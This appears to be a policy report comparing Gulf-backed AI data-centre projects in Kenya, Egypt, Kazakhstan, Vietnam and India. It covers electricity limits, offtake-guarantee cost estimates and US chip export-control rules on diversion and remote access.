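Analysts disputed Ruto's claim, and the share is under a third of Kenya's installed capacity. "Half" is about right as a share of the electricity Kenya uses in a year, but only for the 1 GW that the partners hoped to reach eventually, which would also have needed more geothermal power than the whole country has. The first phase needed a tenth as much power as Ruto said.

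Even 100 MW would have been hard to supply in the evening. Kenyan demand peaks between 7 and 9 pm, when solar panels produce nothing and wind farms may produce little. Without solar and wind, Kenya has about 2,446 MW of usable capacity according to EPRA's figures, 7 MW more than the record peak. The margin is smaller in a dry year, because hydroelectric dams supply a third of that capacity. A cloud region has to run around the clock, so it can't shift work to the night, when power is plentiful, as a factory can.

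Kenya was already cutting power to some areas every day between 5 and 10 pm, Ruto said in Doha, according to Kimani (2026), in *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. The Standard's *Power demand hits new high in November amid generation fears* reported that the energy ministry expected new plants to add 133 MW by the end of 2026. Peak demand had grown by 151 MW in the previous year alone. Kenya Power, the national distributor, still reports a large evening shortfall alongside a daytime surplus and wants new producers to cover the shortfall, according to Kamau, in *Kenya Power seeks new electricity producers to avert blackouts*.

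### The dispute over guaranteed payments

In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gave a second explanation. It cited unnamed people who said that Microsoft and G42 had asked the Kenyan government to pay for a certain amount of capacity every year. The government could not guarantee as much as they wanted, and the talks broke down. The same people said the partners might scale the project back.

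The partners had reason to want such an offtake guarantee because they could not count on filling the site. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) cites a 2025 industry estimate that put the live load of all East Africa's data centres at 30 MW. The first phase at Olkaria would have been more than three times that size.

The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* calls the request for guaranteed sales unusual, because large cloud companies do not normally ask this of host governments. It also suggests that lenders want guaranteed revenue in countries they consider risky. Both points are plausible, but the article gives no source for either.

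Sandy Okoth, who runs the investment deal room at the state agency Invest Kenya, said that G42 wanted state guarantees for the full scale-up to 1 GW, and that these would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment". The government instead proposed cheaper off-peak electricity and a rule that would let a private buyer contract directly with a power producer and use the state's transmission lines.

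The dispute over money began before Ruto's remarks about power. During 2025 the technology ministry asked the National Treasury to release funds for the project, and the Treasury did not approve the request, according to officials cited in Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). By the time of a meeting in August 2025, officials and Microsoft executives knew the site would miss its May 2026 target.

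The guarantee explains the delay to the first phase better than a lack of electricity does. Engineers could plausibly have met a load of 4 per cent of peak demand with one new geothermal plant, and the site stood on a geothermal field. Ruto also had a political use for the electricity argument. He faces an election in 2027, and he cited the data centre while defending a contested plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, partly by selling state assets. But the evidence on the guarantee is incomplete, because most of it comes from unnamed people and both companies declined to comment.

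### What a guarantee could cost

Neither side has published the sum that the partners asked for. A rough calculation can show the scale, under these assumptions:

- Blackwell machines fill the 100 MW site. They cost $1.3 billion, and the investors recover that over five years.
- The building and its power equipment cost $1 billion, and the investors recover that over twenty years.
- Electricity costs 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and the site runs at full power.
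- The investors want a return of 10 per cent a year on the whole $2.3 billion.
- Kenya's state budget is Ksh 4.3 trillion, about its size in the year to June 2026. That is $33 billion at EPRA's exchange rate of Ksh 129 to the dollar.

| Yearly cost | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Machines | 260 |
| Building and power equipment | 50 |
| Electricity (876 GWh) | 88 |
| Return to investors | 230 |
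| **Total** | **628** |

A guarantee for the whole site would commit Kenya to about $630 million a year, or 1.9 per cent of the budget, and a guarantee for half of it to about 0.9 per cent. The same terms for 1 GW would commit it to $6.3 billion a year, or 19 per cent of the budget. If Okoth is right that G42 wanted a guarantee for the full scale-up, the size of that commitment would explain why the Treasury balked.

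The true figure could be much higher or lower. Ordinary cloud servers would cost less than Blackwells. Kenya would also save some of what it now spends on its own computing, and it might resell spare capacity. But at retail prices the bill would be much larger. In May 2026 an hour on one H100 cost an average of $7.32 worldwide and $13.55 in Africa. At the worldwide price, 35,000 chips would cost $2.2 billion a year, though a customer that rents a whole site for several years should pay far less than retail.

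### Where the Kenyan project stands

The ministry says the project "is not failed or withdrawn", according to The Next Web. John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary, told Bloomberg in May 2026 that talks were continuing and that the scale of the data centre "still requires some structuring". Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, said Ruto had meant to draw attention to the energy shortage and had not announced a suspension. Bloomberg also reported discussions with EcoCloud, a local developer, about a smaller 60 MW site.

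Outsiders have been less hopeful. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) called the project suspended. In September, Microsoft chose Angela Nganga as its new head for East Africa. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, noted that her background was in government relations and that she had inherited the company's "most stalled" African project. The appointment might mean Microsoft wants to reopen the negotiations, but it could equally be routine.

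Another part of the 2024 package is in doubt. Microsoft had offered developers from its Nairobi development centre, which then had 500 staff, as mentors for the innovation lab. According to *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026), staff there heard on 12 October 2026 that the centre's engineering operations would close.

Other companies have made more progress in Kenya with smaller plans. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, began work in September 2025 on a 44 MW data centre near Nairobi and expected to finish in 2026. Oracle is preparing a cloud region in space it rents at a Nairobi data centre owned by iXAfrica, a local operator, so it does not need a new campus or power plant of its own. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reported that Tanui met an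 Oracle executive on 13 November 2026 to discuss bringing the region online.

Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, has instead proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*. None of the Amaco, Nxtra and Oracle projects is known to involve Gulf money.

### Power in the rest of Africa

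Kenya's grid is large compared with its neighbours'. allAfrica's *Kenya Tops East Africa in Power Demand and Renewable Energy Generation* (2025) gives peak power demand for the next four countries, and CairoScene's *Power Demand in Egypt Hits Record 40,000 MW During Heatwave* (2026) gives Egypt's.

| Country | Peak demand (MW) | 100 MW site as a share | 1 GW site as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 40,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
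| Kenya | 2,439 | 4% | 41% |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 2,174 | 5% | 46% |
| Tanzania | 1,944 | 5% | 51% |
| Uganda | 1,176 | 9% | 85% |
| Rwanda | 262 | 38% | 382% |

A data centre of a size routine in Texas or Abu Dhabi would dominate demand on most of these grids. Some engineers therefore recommend building small data centres next to power stations, which avoids long waits for new transmission lines. These small sites would suit inference better than training large models.

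Africa has about 0.6 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential, whose figure covers data centres of every kind. Renting an H100 chip there costs 85 per cent more than the world average, which the head of the price-tracking company Signwl blames on limited supply and the cost of energy. Investors could undercut that price if they built enough capacity, but they would still have to find customers for it.

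### The "AI for Development" initiative

The UAE made a second $1 billion promise at the G20 summit in Johannesburg on 22 November 2025. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, announced "AI for Development", a programme to finance AI projects across Africa. The Abu Dhabi Exports Office runs it with the UAE's foreign aid agency, according to Gulf News' *UAE launches $1 billion 'AI for Development' initiative*.

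The UAE did not say at the launch how it would divide the money between loans, export credit and grants. The choice of the exports office, which usually lends to foreign customers of Emirati companies, points towards credit that African states would have to repay. The office's chairman, Mohamed Saif Al Suwaidi, said one aim was to "empower UAE enterprises" to carry out the projects. Some of the money could be grants, since the aid agency is also involved.

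There is no public figure for how much of the $1 billion has been paid out, so it is only an announced sum. It is small compared with the UAE's investments in Africa between 2020 and 2024, which an Emirati minister put at $118.6 billion.

It is also unclear how much of the programme is compute. Ghanem reports in *UAE announces $1 billion initiative to expand AI infrastructure across Africa* that the UAE promised access to AI computing power, along with technical expertise and projects in education, farming, health care, digital identity and climate adaptation. The UAE could provide that access without building data centres in Africa, since a ministry in Accra could use machines in Abu Dhabi over the network.

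The UAE's $1 billion could buy at most about 385 Blackwell racks at $2.6 million each. These would hold some 27,700 chips and draw roughly 70 to 90 MW, including cooling and other overhead. If a tenth of the money went on racks, the programme would buy about 2,800 chips for all of Africa. The second case seems closer to what the UAE described, because most of the listed projects consist of software, training and services.

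### A Saudi-backed developer in Egypt

The newest African project is a $750 million AI data centre in Egypt's New Administrative Capital, which the country is building east of Cairo. The American technology company Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom Properties, a Saudi-backed developer, announced it in November 2026. XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026) calls both partners American in its headline but describes Magnom as Saudi-backed in its text. That description does not show whether the money comes from the Saudi state or from private investors.

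Even if the developers spent the whole budget on Blackwell racks, they would get about 20,800 chips, enough to fill a site of 50 to 65 MW. Egypt's grid could easily supply that, as it would add less than 0.2 per cent to the country's record peak demand. The chips may be harder to obtain than the electricity, because Egypt is in Country Group D:4 and exporters therefore need an American licence to send advanced chips there. The developers also have to find tenants, as Microsoft and G42 had to in Kenya, and they have not named any.

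None of the three Gulf-backed plans has produced a running data centre. The table compares them with the two projects in Kenya that have moved further without known Gulf money.

| Project | Gulf party | Announced | Contracted | Built | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkaria, Kenya | G42 | $1 billion package; about 100 MW, later 1 GW | Letter of intent; no binding contract public | Nothing | Nothing |
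| "AI for Development", across Africa | Abu Dhabi Exports Office and UAE aid agency | $1 billion; compute share not stated | No project contracts public | Nothing known | Nothing known |
| New Administrative Capital, Egypt | Magnom Properties (Saudi-backed) | $750 million | Partnership between the developers | Nothing known | Nothing |
| Nxtra, near Nairobi | None known | 44 MW | Yes | Under construction since September 2025 | Not confirmed |
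| Oracle cloud region, Nairobi | None known | Size not stated | Host chosen in January 2026 | Uses iXAfrica's data centre | Not yet |

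## 2025 and 2026: Gulf-built computing in Asia

In July 2025 Kazakhstan launched Alem.Cloud, a computer in Astana with 496 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Presight, the data-analytics company of the Emirati group G42, helped design it, but the Kazakh state, rather than a Gulf investor, bought the machine and owns it. Alem.Cloud is already running, while no Gulf-backed computing project in Africa is yet.

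### Who paid for Alem.Cloud, and who runs it

The project began in 2024, when Kazakhstan's digital ministry, Presight and the country's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, agreed the main terms for a supercomputer and a new data centre, according to El.kz's *Kazakhstan signs agreement with Presight AI Ltd. to create a supercomputer*. The first machines were to go into an existing data centre of National Information Technologies (NIT), the state company behind Kazakhstan's online public services. Presight and Samruk-Kazyna also formed a joint venture but did not disclose a sum or a timetable, according to EnterpriseAM's *UAE’s Presight and Samruk-Kazyna will build a data hub in Kazakhstan*.

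Accounts of the purchase differ. In May 2025, when the hardware arrived, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Unveils Central Asia's Most Powerful Supercomputer* (2025) reported that it came under the ministry's agreement with Presight. The ministry later said in The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's First Supercomputer* that NIT had made the agreement with Nvidia's official global distributor. Both could be true if the Presight agreement set out the project and NIT then ordered the equipment.

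The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world* credits Presight with "support in designing high-performance computing clusters" and with developing the country's AI ecosystem. When the supercomputer opened, Presight (2025) described itself as a strategic partner and did not mention putting in any money.

Deputy minister Kanish Tuleushin gave the clearest statement of the cost in April 2025, when he said Kazakhstan would invest $40 million to $50 million (Azernews' *Kazakhstan to invest $50 million in supercomputer development* (2025)). That is $80,000 to $100,000 a chip. At ChinaTalk's price for a Blackwell rack, a newer and faster chip costs about $36,000, including its share of the rack. Tuleushin's figure probably covered storage, networking and security software as well as servers. He gave it before most of the hardware had arrived, so the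 final cost may have differed.

NIT operates the machine, and Astana Hub, the state technology park, explains how to rent time on it. Any legal entity can apply, including ministries, universities, start-ups and private companies. The applicant chooses the number of chips and the rental period, describes its project, gets a price from an online calculator and signs with the organisation's electronic signature. NIT therefore knows which organisation is renting the chips, although the signature does not prove what the organisation does with them. The ministry gives priority to about a dozen fields, including health care, oil and gas, farming and cybersecurity.

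Kazakhstan is in Country Group D:1, so an exporter needs an American licence to send H200s there. Under the 2023 rules, American officials would probably approve a sale to a Kazakh state company.

### Two exaflops or 20 petaflops

Kazakh officials call Alem.Cloud a two-exaflop machine. TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists it at 20.48 petaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, or 1,000 petaflops, so the official figure is almost 100 times as high, but the two figures count different kinds of calculation.

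The ministry's figure is a theoretical maximum for calculations with 8-bit numbers, equal to about 4 petaflops a chip. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, whose score under American export rules implies only about 2 petaflops. Nvidia reaches the higher rate by assuming that half the numbers in a model are zeros, which the chip can skip. Few models in practical use have that many zeros.

TOP500 uses a test called Linpack, in which a computer solves a set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Alem.Cloud solved a set of about 2.4 million equations. This precision matters for simulating the weather or a chemical reaction, but AI chips process 64-bit numbers much more slowly than shorter ones.

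The test also appears to have used only part of the machine. Kazakhtelecom, the state-controlled telecoms company, has a similar computer with 400 H200 chips, and TOP500 lists it with 57,600 processor cores, or 144 per chip. At the same ratio, Alem.Cloud's 66,816 cores would mean 464 chips.

| What the figure counts | Petaflops |
|---|---|
| 496 chips, 8-bit numbers, skipping zeros | about 2,000 |
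| 496 chips, 8-bit numbers, no skipping | about 1,000 |
| Probably 464 chips, 64-bit numbers, theoretical maximum | 25.34 |
| Probably 464 chips, 64-bit numbers, measured | 20.48 |

The figure of 1,000 is the most useful for AI, because developers mostly train and run models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Officials have had trouble with the units too. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister responsible, told The Astana Times that the machine does in one second what would take all eight billion people "over four days" at one calculation a second each. Matching one second of the machine's work would take them about eight years if it runs at two exaflops, and about a month if it runs at the Linpack speed.

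Alem.Cloud fell from 86th in November 2025 to 104th in June 2026 because newer machines overtook it while its measured speed stayed the same. A 100 MW commercial AI data centre can hold about 70 times as many chips. Nvidia rates an H200 at up to 700 watts, so Alem.Cloud's chips draw up to about 0.35 MW in total, and the whole machine probably needs less than 1 MW.

### What Presight gets out of it

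If Presight did not invest, it collects no rent on the chips, and its return has to come from other contracts. It has several in Kazakhstan. At the launch, its executives briefed President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev on a "smart city" project with Astana's city government. Presight was building a data centre and a command centre for the project and installing software to analyse the city's data. By then it had more than 50 specialists in the country. Advising on a national supercomputer can help a company that sells analytics to governments get to know potential customers in the ministries.

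The work also fits a wider Emirati plan. Hussain's *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global South tech ‘bridge’* describes a two-part AI strategy of taking large stakes in American developers and exporting language models to markets that services such as ChatGPT serve poorly. The joint venture with Samruk-Kazyna included a Kazakh-language model in its first stage. An Emirati company can do this kind of work on chips it does not own.

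Kazakhstan has not depended on Presight for later machines. Kazakhtelecom has installed 480 of Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model, alongside its 400 H200s, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026). With Alem.Cloud, that makes 1,376 chips, and Presight has a known role in just over a third of them. Samruk-Kazyna's chairman said in June 2026 that another B300 cluster would open near Astana in October (Interfax-Kazakhstan (2026)). On 23 October Tokayev said that two supercomputers were in use and a third with "very high" performance was being prepared (Озмитель (2026), *Уже третий суперкомпьютер планируют запустить в Казахстане*). He may have meant the cluster near Astana.

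### Firebird's rival route

Kazakhstan's largest AI project has a US-based partner, Firebird, which builds AI data centres. In 2026 the government and Kazakhtelecom signed agreements with it for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town in the north, at a headline value of $10 billion. The government wants the site to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips, about 200 times as many as Alem.Cloud has.

The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley* describes a framework agreement between Firebird and the AI ministry, and a binding term sheet between Firebird and Kazakhtelecom that sets the technical and organisational terms. The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* calls the $10 billion a potential total and says the $5 billion first phase is firmer, though it still depends on finance, electricity and chips arriving on time. Nvidia attended the signing as a supplier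 and is not financing the project.

The division of labour is quite different from Alem.Cloud's. Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary is to obtain and finance the computing equipment, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. Kazakhstan offers land, tax breaks and cheap electricity. Most of the computing is for foreign customers. Bagdat Mussin, Kazakhtelecom's chairman, said Firebird already had service agreements with "major global players", whom he did not name. Mussin signed the 2024 agreement with Presight when he was digital minister.

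Firebird, a little-known American company, also brought a US licence to export chips to Ekibastuz, in Kazakhstan. The licence covers 45,000 Grace Blackwell chips, ServerNews reported in October 2026, citing Nvidia. G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had each received permission for up to 35,000 in their first approvals, in November 2025, after months of lobbying. Firebird's licence may be larger partly because American officials had more practice with such licences by 2026.

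Firebird had already taken this route in Armenia, where it opened a data centre in August 2026. Constantin (2026) argues in *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* that the US export licence mattered more than the number of chips, and notes that a Kazakh minister came to the opening. Firebird plans to have more than 70,000 chips and 300 MW in Armenia by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*.

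Builders are at work in Ekibastuz, but no chips are running there. ServerNews' *Firebird AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* (2026) gives the position in November:

| Site or phase | Size | Stage in November 2026 | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First data centre | 68 MW | Builders laying foundations | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Firebird's data centre | 164 MW | 70 per cent of earthworks complete | Third quarter of 2027 |
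| Third data centre | 72 MW | Planned | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Second phase, with Firebird, Gaw Capital and Boosteroid | 480 MW | Preliminary agreements | Not stated |
| Further sites | 240 MW | Talks with three other companies | Not stated |

These sizes have changed considerably. In June the prime minister promised 125 MW in the first half of 2027 and another 125 MW in 2028, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan to launch first Data Center Valley facility in H1 2027* (2026). A separate government progress report, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region*, put the first facility at 50 MW. Firebird's part rose from 125 MW to 164 MW.

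The 45,000 licensed chips would fit, since they need about 129 MW at 35,000 chips per 100 MW. They would cost about $1.6 billion at ChinaTalk's price. Madiyev forecasts that the full 100,000 chips will earn at least $3 billion a year in exports, which works out to $3.42 an hour per chip if customers use every chip around the clock. That price is modest, since an hour on an older H100 cost an average of $7.32 worldwide in May 2026, but keeping every chip in constant use would be harder.

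Gulf investors could still join. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan in Talks With Global Tech Giants for Data Center Valley* reported in April that the government was in talks with Microsoft, OpenAI, G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, and hoped to attract about $30 billion. In July Tokayev said that Amazon and G42 had "already begun taking their places" in the project (Interfax's *Amazon, G42 begin taking up places in Kazakhstan's planned Data Center Valley* (2026)). The roles and investments of Amazon and G42 are not public, and ServerNews did not name G42 or Mubadala among the investors in November, so Tokayev's phrase is best read as a statement of interest.

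The newcomers include Gaw Capital, a private investment firm in Hong Kong, and Boosteroid, a cloud-gaming company. The state money comes from Kazakhstan's own Samruk-Kazyna and Kazakhtelecom, so Kazakhstan has put more into working AI machines on its territory than any other middle power has.

### Vietnam and India

G42's plan for Vietnam is more like its plan for Kenya than like Alem.Cloud. In 2026 it signed a framework agreement with FPT, Vietnam's largest IT services company, and Viet Thai Group, a conglomerate in retail, food and logistics. The partners want to build cloud and AI capacity at three data-centre sites for government and private customers, according to Computer Weekly's *G42 expands global AI ambitions with sovereign cloud partnership in Vietnam*. They did not give the planned capacity in megawatts or chips.

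The sum attached to the deal is unusual because it consists of "consumption commitments", or promises to buy computing, rather than investment. The commitments are worth up to $1 billion, but the partners did not say who would do the buying or over how many years.

A 100 MW site full of Blackwell chips would cost about $630 million a year, based on the estimate for Kenya. At that rate, the $1 billion in commitments would cover roughly 32 MW if customers spent all of it over five years, or a little over 10 MW at each Vietnamese site. Over ten years, it would cover about 16 MW. The sites could be larger if most of the work is not AI, because ordinary cloud servers cost less than AI chips.

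At the signing, FPT's chairman, Truong Gia Binh, spoke of turning commitments "into real implementation". The partners then still had to divide the work between public and private customers, obtain approval for government bodies to use public cloud services and begin developing the sites. Vietnam was in Country Group D:1 when the 2023 chip controls took effect, so the sites may also need American licences.

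The Cerebras supercomputer that G42 has agreed to deploy in India should face fewer American obstacles than the Kazakh or Vietnamese projects, because India is in Country Group A:5 and is therefore exempt from the 2023 licence requirement. The supercomputer is not known to be running either.

The table sets the projects side by side. "Stage" refers to the machines themselves, and not to the buildings or the signatures.

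| Project | Money | Size | Owner | Operator | Tenants | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud, Kazakhstan (Presight advised) | $40–50 million, from the state | 496 H200 chips | NIT, a state company | NIT | Kazakh public bodies, universities and companies | Running since July 2025 |
| Kazakhtelecom's machines, Kazakhstan (no known Gulf role) | Not stated | 400 H200 and 480 B300 chips | Kazakhtelecom | Kazakhtelecom | Companies and developers | Installed |
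| Firebird at Ekibastuz, Kazakhstan (no known Gulf role) | $5 billion first phase; $10 billion potential total | 164 MW; licence for 45,000 chips | Joint venture with Kazakhtelecom | Not stated | Unnamed foreign companies | No chips running; opening due in late 2027 |
| G42, FPT and Viet Thai, Vietnam | Up to $1 billion of promised purchases | Three sites; megawatts not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Public and private customers | No chips known to be running |

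### Why Kazakhstan has moved further than Kenya

There is too little evidence to conclude that Gulf projects do better in Asia than in Africa. Only one Asian project with a Gulf partner is running, and it has fewer than 500 chips, which the host country bought. The Vietnamese agreement is about as far along as the letter of intent that Microsoft and G42 signed with Kenya in 2024. That leaves only the difference between Kazakhstan and Kenya, and two countries are a small sample.

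American chip controls do not explain it. Exporters needed a licence for Kazakhstan and none for Kenya, yet Kazakhstan is the one with chips.

Electricity explains some of it, since Kazakhstan's grid is about eight times the size of Kenya's. The Kazakh figures below come from Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions*, and the shares are calculated for a site running at full power all year.

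| | Kenya | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 3,193 MW | 27,100 MW |
| Electricity used in a year | about 15,600 GWh | 124,600 GWh |
| Share taken by a 100 MW site | 6% | 0.7% |
| Share taken by a 1 GW site | 56% | 7% |

That makes it much easier to host a very large site in Kazakhstan, but the country does not have electricity to spare. In 2025 it used about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours more than it generated. Orda.kz estimates that 300 MW of data centres would use 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would widen the gap to about 4.1 billion if nothing else changed. The energy ministry expects a stable surplus in 2029. The main new power station at Ekibastuz is due to open in stages from 2029 to 2032. The first data centres are due at least two years earlier, so they will have to draw on existing plants.

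Zhakyp Khairushev of Kazakhstan's national chamber of entrepreneurs told Orda.kz that spare capacity at one power station does not mean the whole country has a surplus. He wants large data centres to pay for their own connections and back-up supply so that households do not. He also warned that a foreign company could install servers in Ekibastuz, take the tax benefits and sell the computing abroad while Kazakhstan kept little of the value. This is a serious objection, since cheap coal power is Kazakhstan's main contribution to the plan. Mussin himself describes the project as turning Ekibastuz coal into digital exports. Ammoun's comparison of Gulf data centres to aluminium smelters applies equally well to Ekibastuz.

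Cheap electricity lowers the total cost only modestly. Investors at Ekibastuz can expect to pay about 2.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity cost that little at the hypothetical 100 MW site in Kenya, instead of 10 cents, the site's yearly electricity bill would fall from $88 million to $22 million, and its total yearly cost from about $630 million to about $560 million. Most of the remaining cost is the chips and the return to investors.

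Electricity also had almost nothing to do with why Alem.Cloud is running. A computer of its size would add about 0.04 per cent to Kenya's record peak demand, so Kenya could have powered one without a new plant.

Kenya could probably have paid for a machine like Alem.Cloud too, since $50 million is about 0.15 per cent of its yearly state budget of $33 billion. Kazakhstan's advantage came partly from what it chose to buy, a small machine that it paid for once and put in a building a state company already had. Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to make a yearly commitment to a site with more than 100 times the power capacity. By the rough estimate, a full guarantee could have cost Kenya more than twelve times the entire price of Alem.Cloud every year.

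The remaining difference between Alem.Cloud and Olkaria is the customers. Kazakhstan did not need to find a tenant before building Alem.Cloud, because the state was willing to own the chips and rent them to its own ministries, universities and companies. If half of the chips stand idle, the treasury loses at most a few tens of millions of dollars. Nobody was willing to take the equivalent risk at Olkaria, where the cost was far higher.

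Large sites need someone to promise payment in advance, and the Asian plans have at least named a source of payment. The Vietnamese partners have their purchase commitments. According to Mussin, Firebird has service agreements with large international companies, whose demand does not depend on how much computing Kazakhstan can use. Orda.kz describes contracts of 10 to 20 years at Ekibastuz under which customers pay for the power capacity they reserve, whether or not they use it. In Kenya, by contrast, the investors had asked the state to pay for unused computing.

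Customers therefore explain the progress at Ekibastuz better than electricity does, but the evidence for them is weaker. The grid figures are public, but the terms of the Vietnamese commitments and the names of Firebird's customers are not. Construction doesn't prove demand, because some past data centres never filled. Firebird is due to switch on its first chips in 2027, which will test whether it has customers to rent them.

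## 2025 and 2026: does the computing reach China?

Chinese companies have obtained restricted American computing through third countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. No documented case involves a data centre that Gulf investors built abroad, but this is only weakly reassuring because almost none of those data centres are running yet. The closest case is in Indonesia, where a Shanghai company rented Blackwell chips from a telecoms operator part-owned by Qatar's Ooredoo.

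Besides diversion and remote access, Chinese companies can obtain restricted computing by having a foreign subsidiary buy chips and use them abroad. American law has long been strict about diversion and foreign subsidiaries, but it did little to restrict remote access until November 2026.

### Diversion and foreign subsidiaries

Diversion to China is illegal unless the US Commerce Department licenses it. The licence requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, so the owner of a data centre in Nairobi would need a licence to sell its old H200s to a buyer in Shanghai, and officials would presume that they should refuse it. In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on some direct sales to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept that presumption for chips already abroad.

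A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence, wherever it is, but for a year many exporters were unsure of this. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement to another part of the regulations, so when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, companies could not tell whether the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

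The Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its licensing rules on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips anywhere outside the United States to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter can therefore send Blackwells to a Kenyan company in Nairobi without a licence, but needs one to send them to a Beijing company's Kenyan subsidiary. In June the bureau added, in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the requirement also covers servers containing the chips.

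Sellers therefore have to trace who owns their customers. The rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, which could matter for Gaw Capital's part in the Ekibastuz project in Kazakhstan. If a company Gaw controls bought the chips, the export would probably be refused. If Gaw paid only for the buildings and an American or Kazakh company bought the chips, the export might be allowed.

The guidance was more lenient about chips already installed, allowing "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing them until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. The bureau did not define "bona fide", and Baker McKenzie (2026) warned operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on customers, add capacity or change their services.

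### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips that their subsidiaries could not buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

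From May 2025, a foreign company that trained AI models for Chinese customers risked being put on the Entity List if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* notes that this could happen even if nobody had broken an export rule. Renting out computing for ordinary commercial use carried no such penalty.

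The bureau closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will directly or indirectly give a Chinese company a "significant volume" of computing. The data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Officials judge each application case by case.

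The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, the score the bureau has used since 2023, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 H200s, which score about 15,800 each, or fewer than 380 Blackwells (about five racks), which score more than twice as high. A Chinese company could rent only about 1 per cent of a 100 MW site before anyone needed a licence. Separate data centres count as one if they share work over a network.

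Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud has 496 H200s, which score about 7.8 million points. That is below the limit, so the operator would not need a licence under the new rule even if it rented every chip to Chinese companies. The American licence for the machine may be stricter, but its terms are not public. In the invented Namibian project, the Indian tenant sublet half of 35,000 Blackwells to a customer in Shanghai, which would have been more than 45 times the limit.

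Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that plans to expand, but much less serious to one that already has all the chips it wants for the next few years.

The rule also exempts recommender systems, the software that chooses what to show a shopper or a social media user. A Chinese social media company can therefore rent thousands of chips for its recommender system. The same chips can train a language model, so the provider has to know that the customer isn't also using them for that.

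The rule restricts remote access only by controlling the chips, because the bureau may lack authority over access itself. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle the question. If it becomes law, the bureau will be able to regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over a network, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, introduced it in June 2026, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

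| Route to a Chinese company | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion into China from a third country | Licence needed; officials presume refusal | Unchanged |
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | Licence needed everywhere; officials presume refusal | Unchanged |
| Rental of more than about 760 H200s or 380 Blackwells | Generally no licence | Licence needed, case by case; recommender systems exempt |
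| Rental below that limit | Generally no licence | Generally no licence |
| Direct purchase of H200s from the United States | Case by case since January 2026 | Unchanged |

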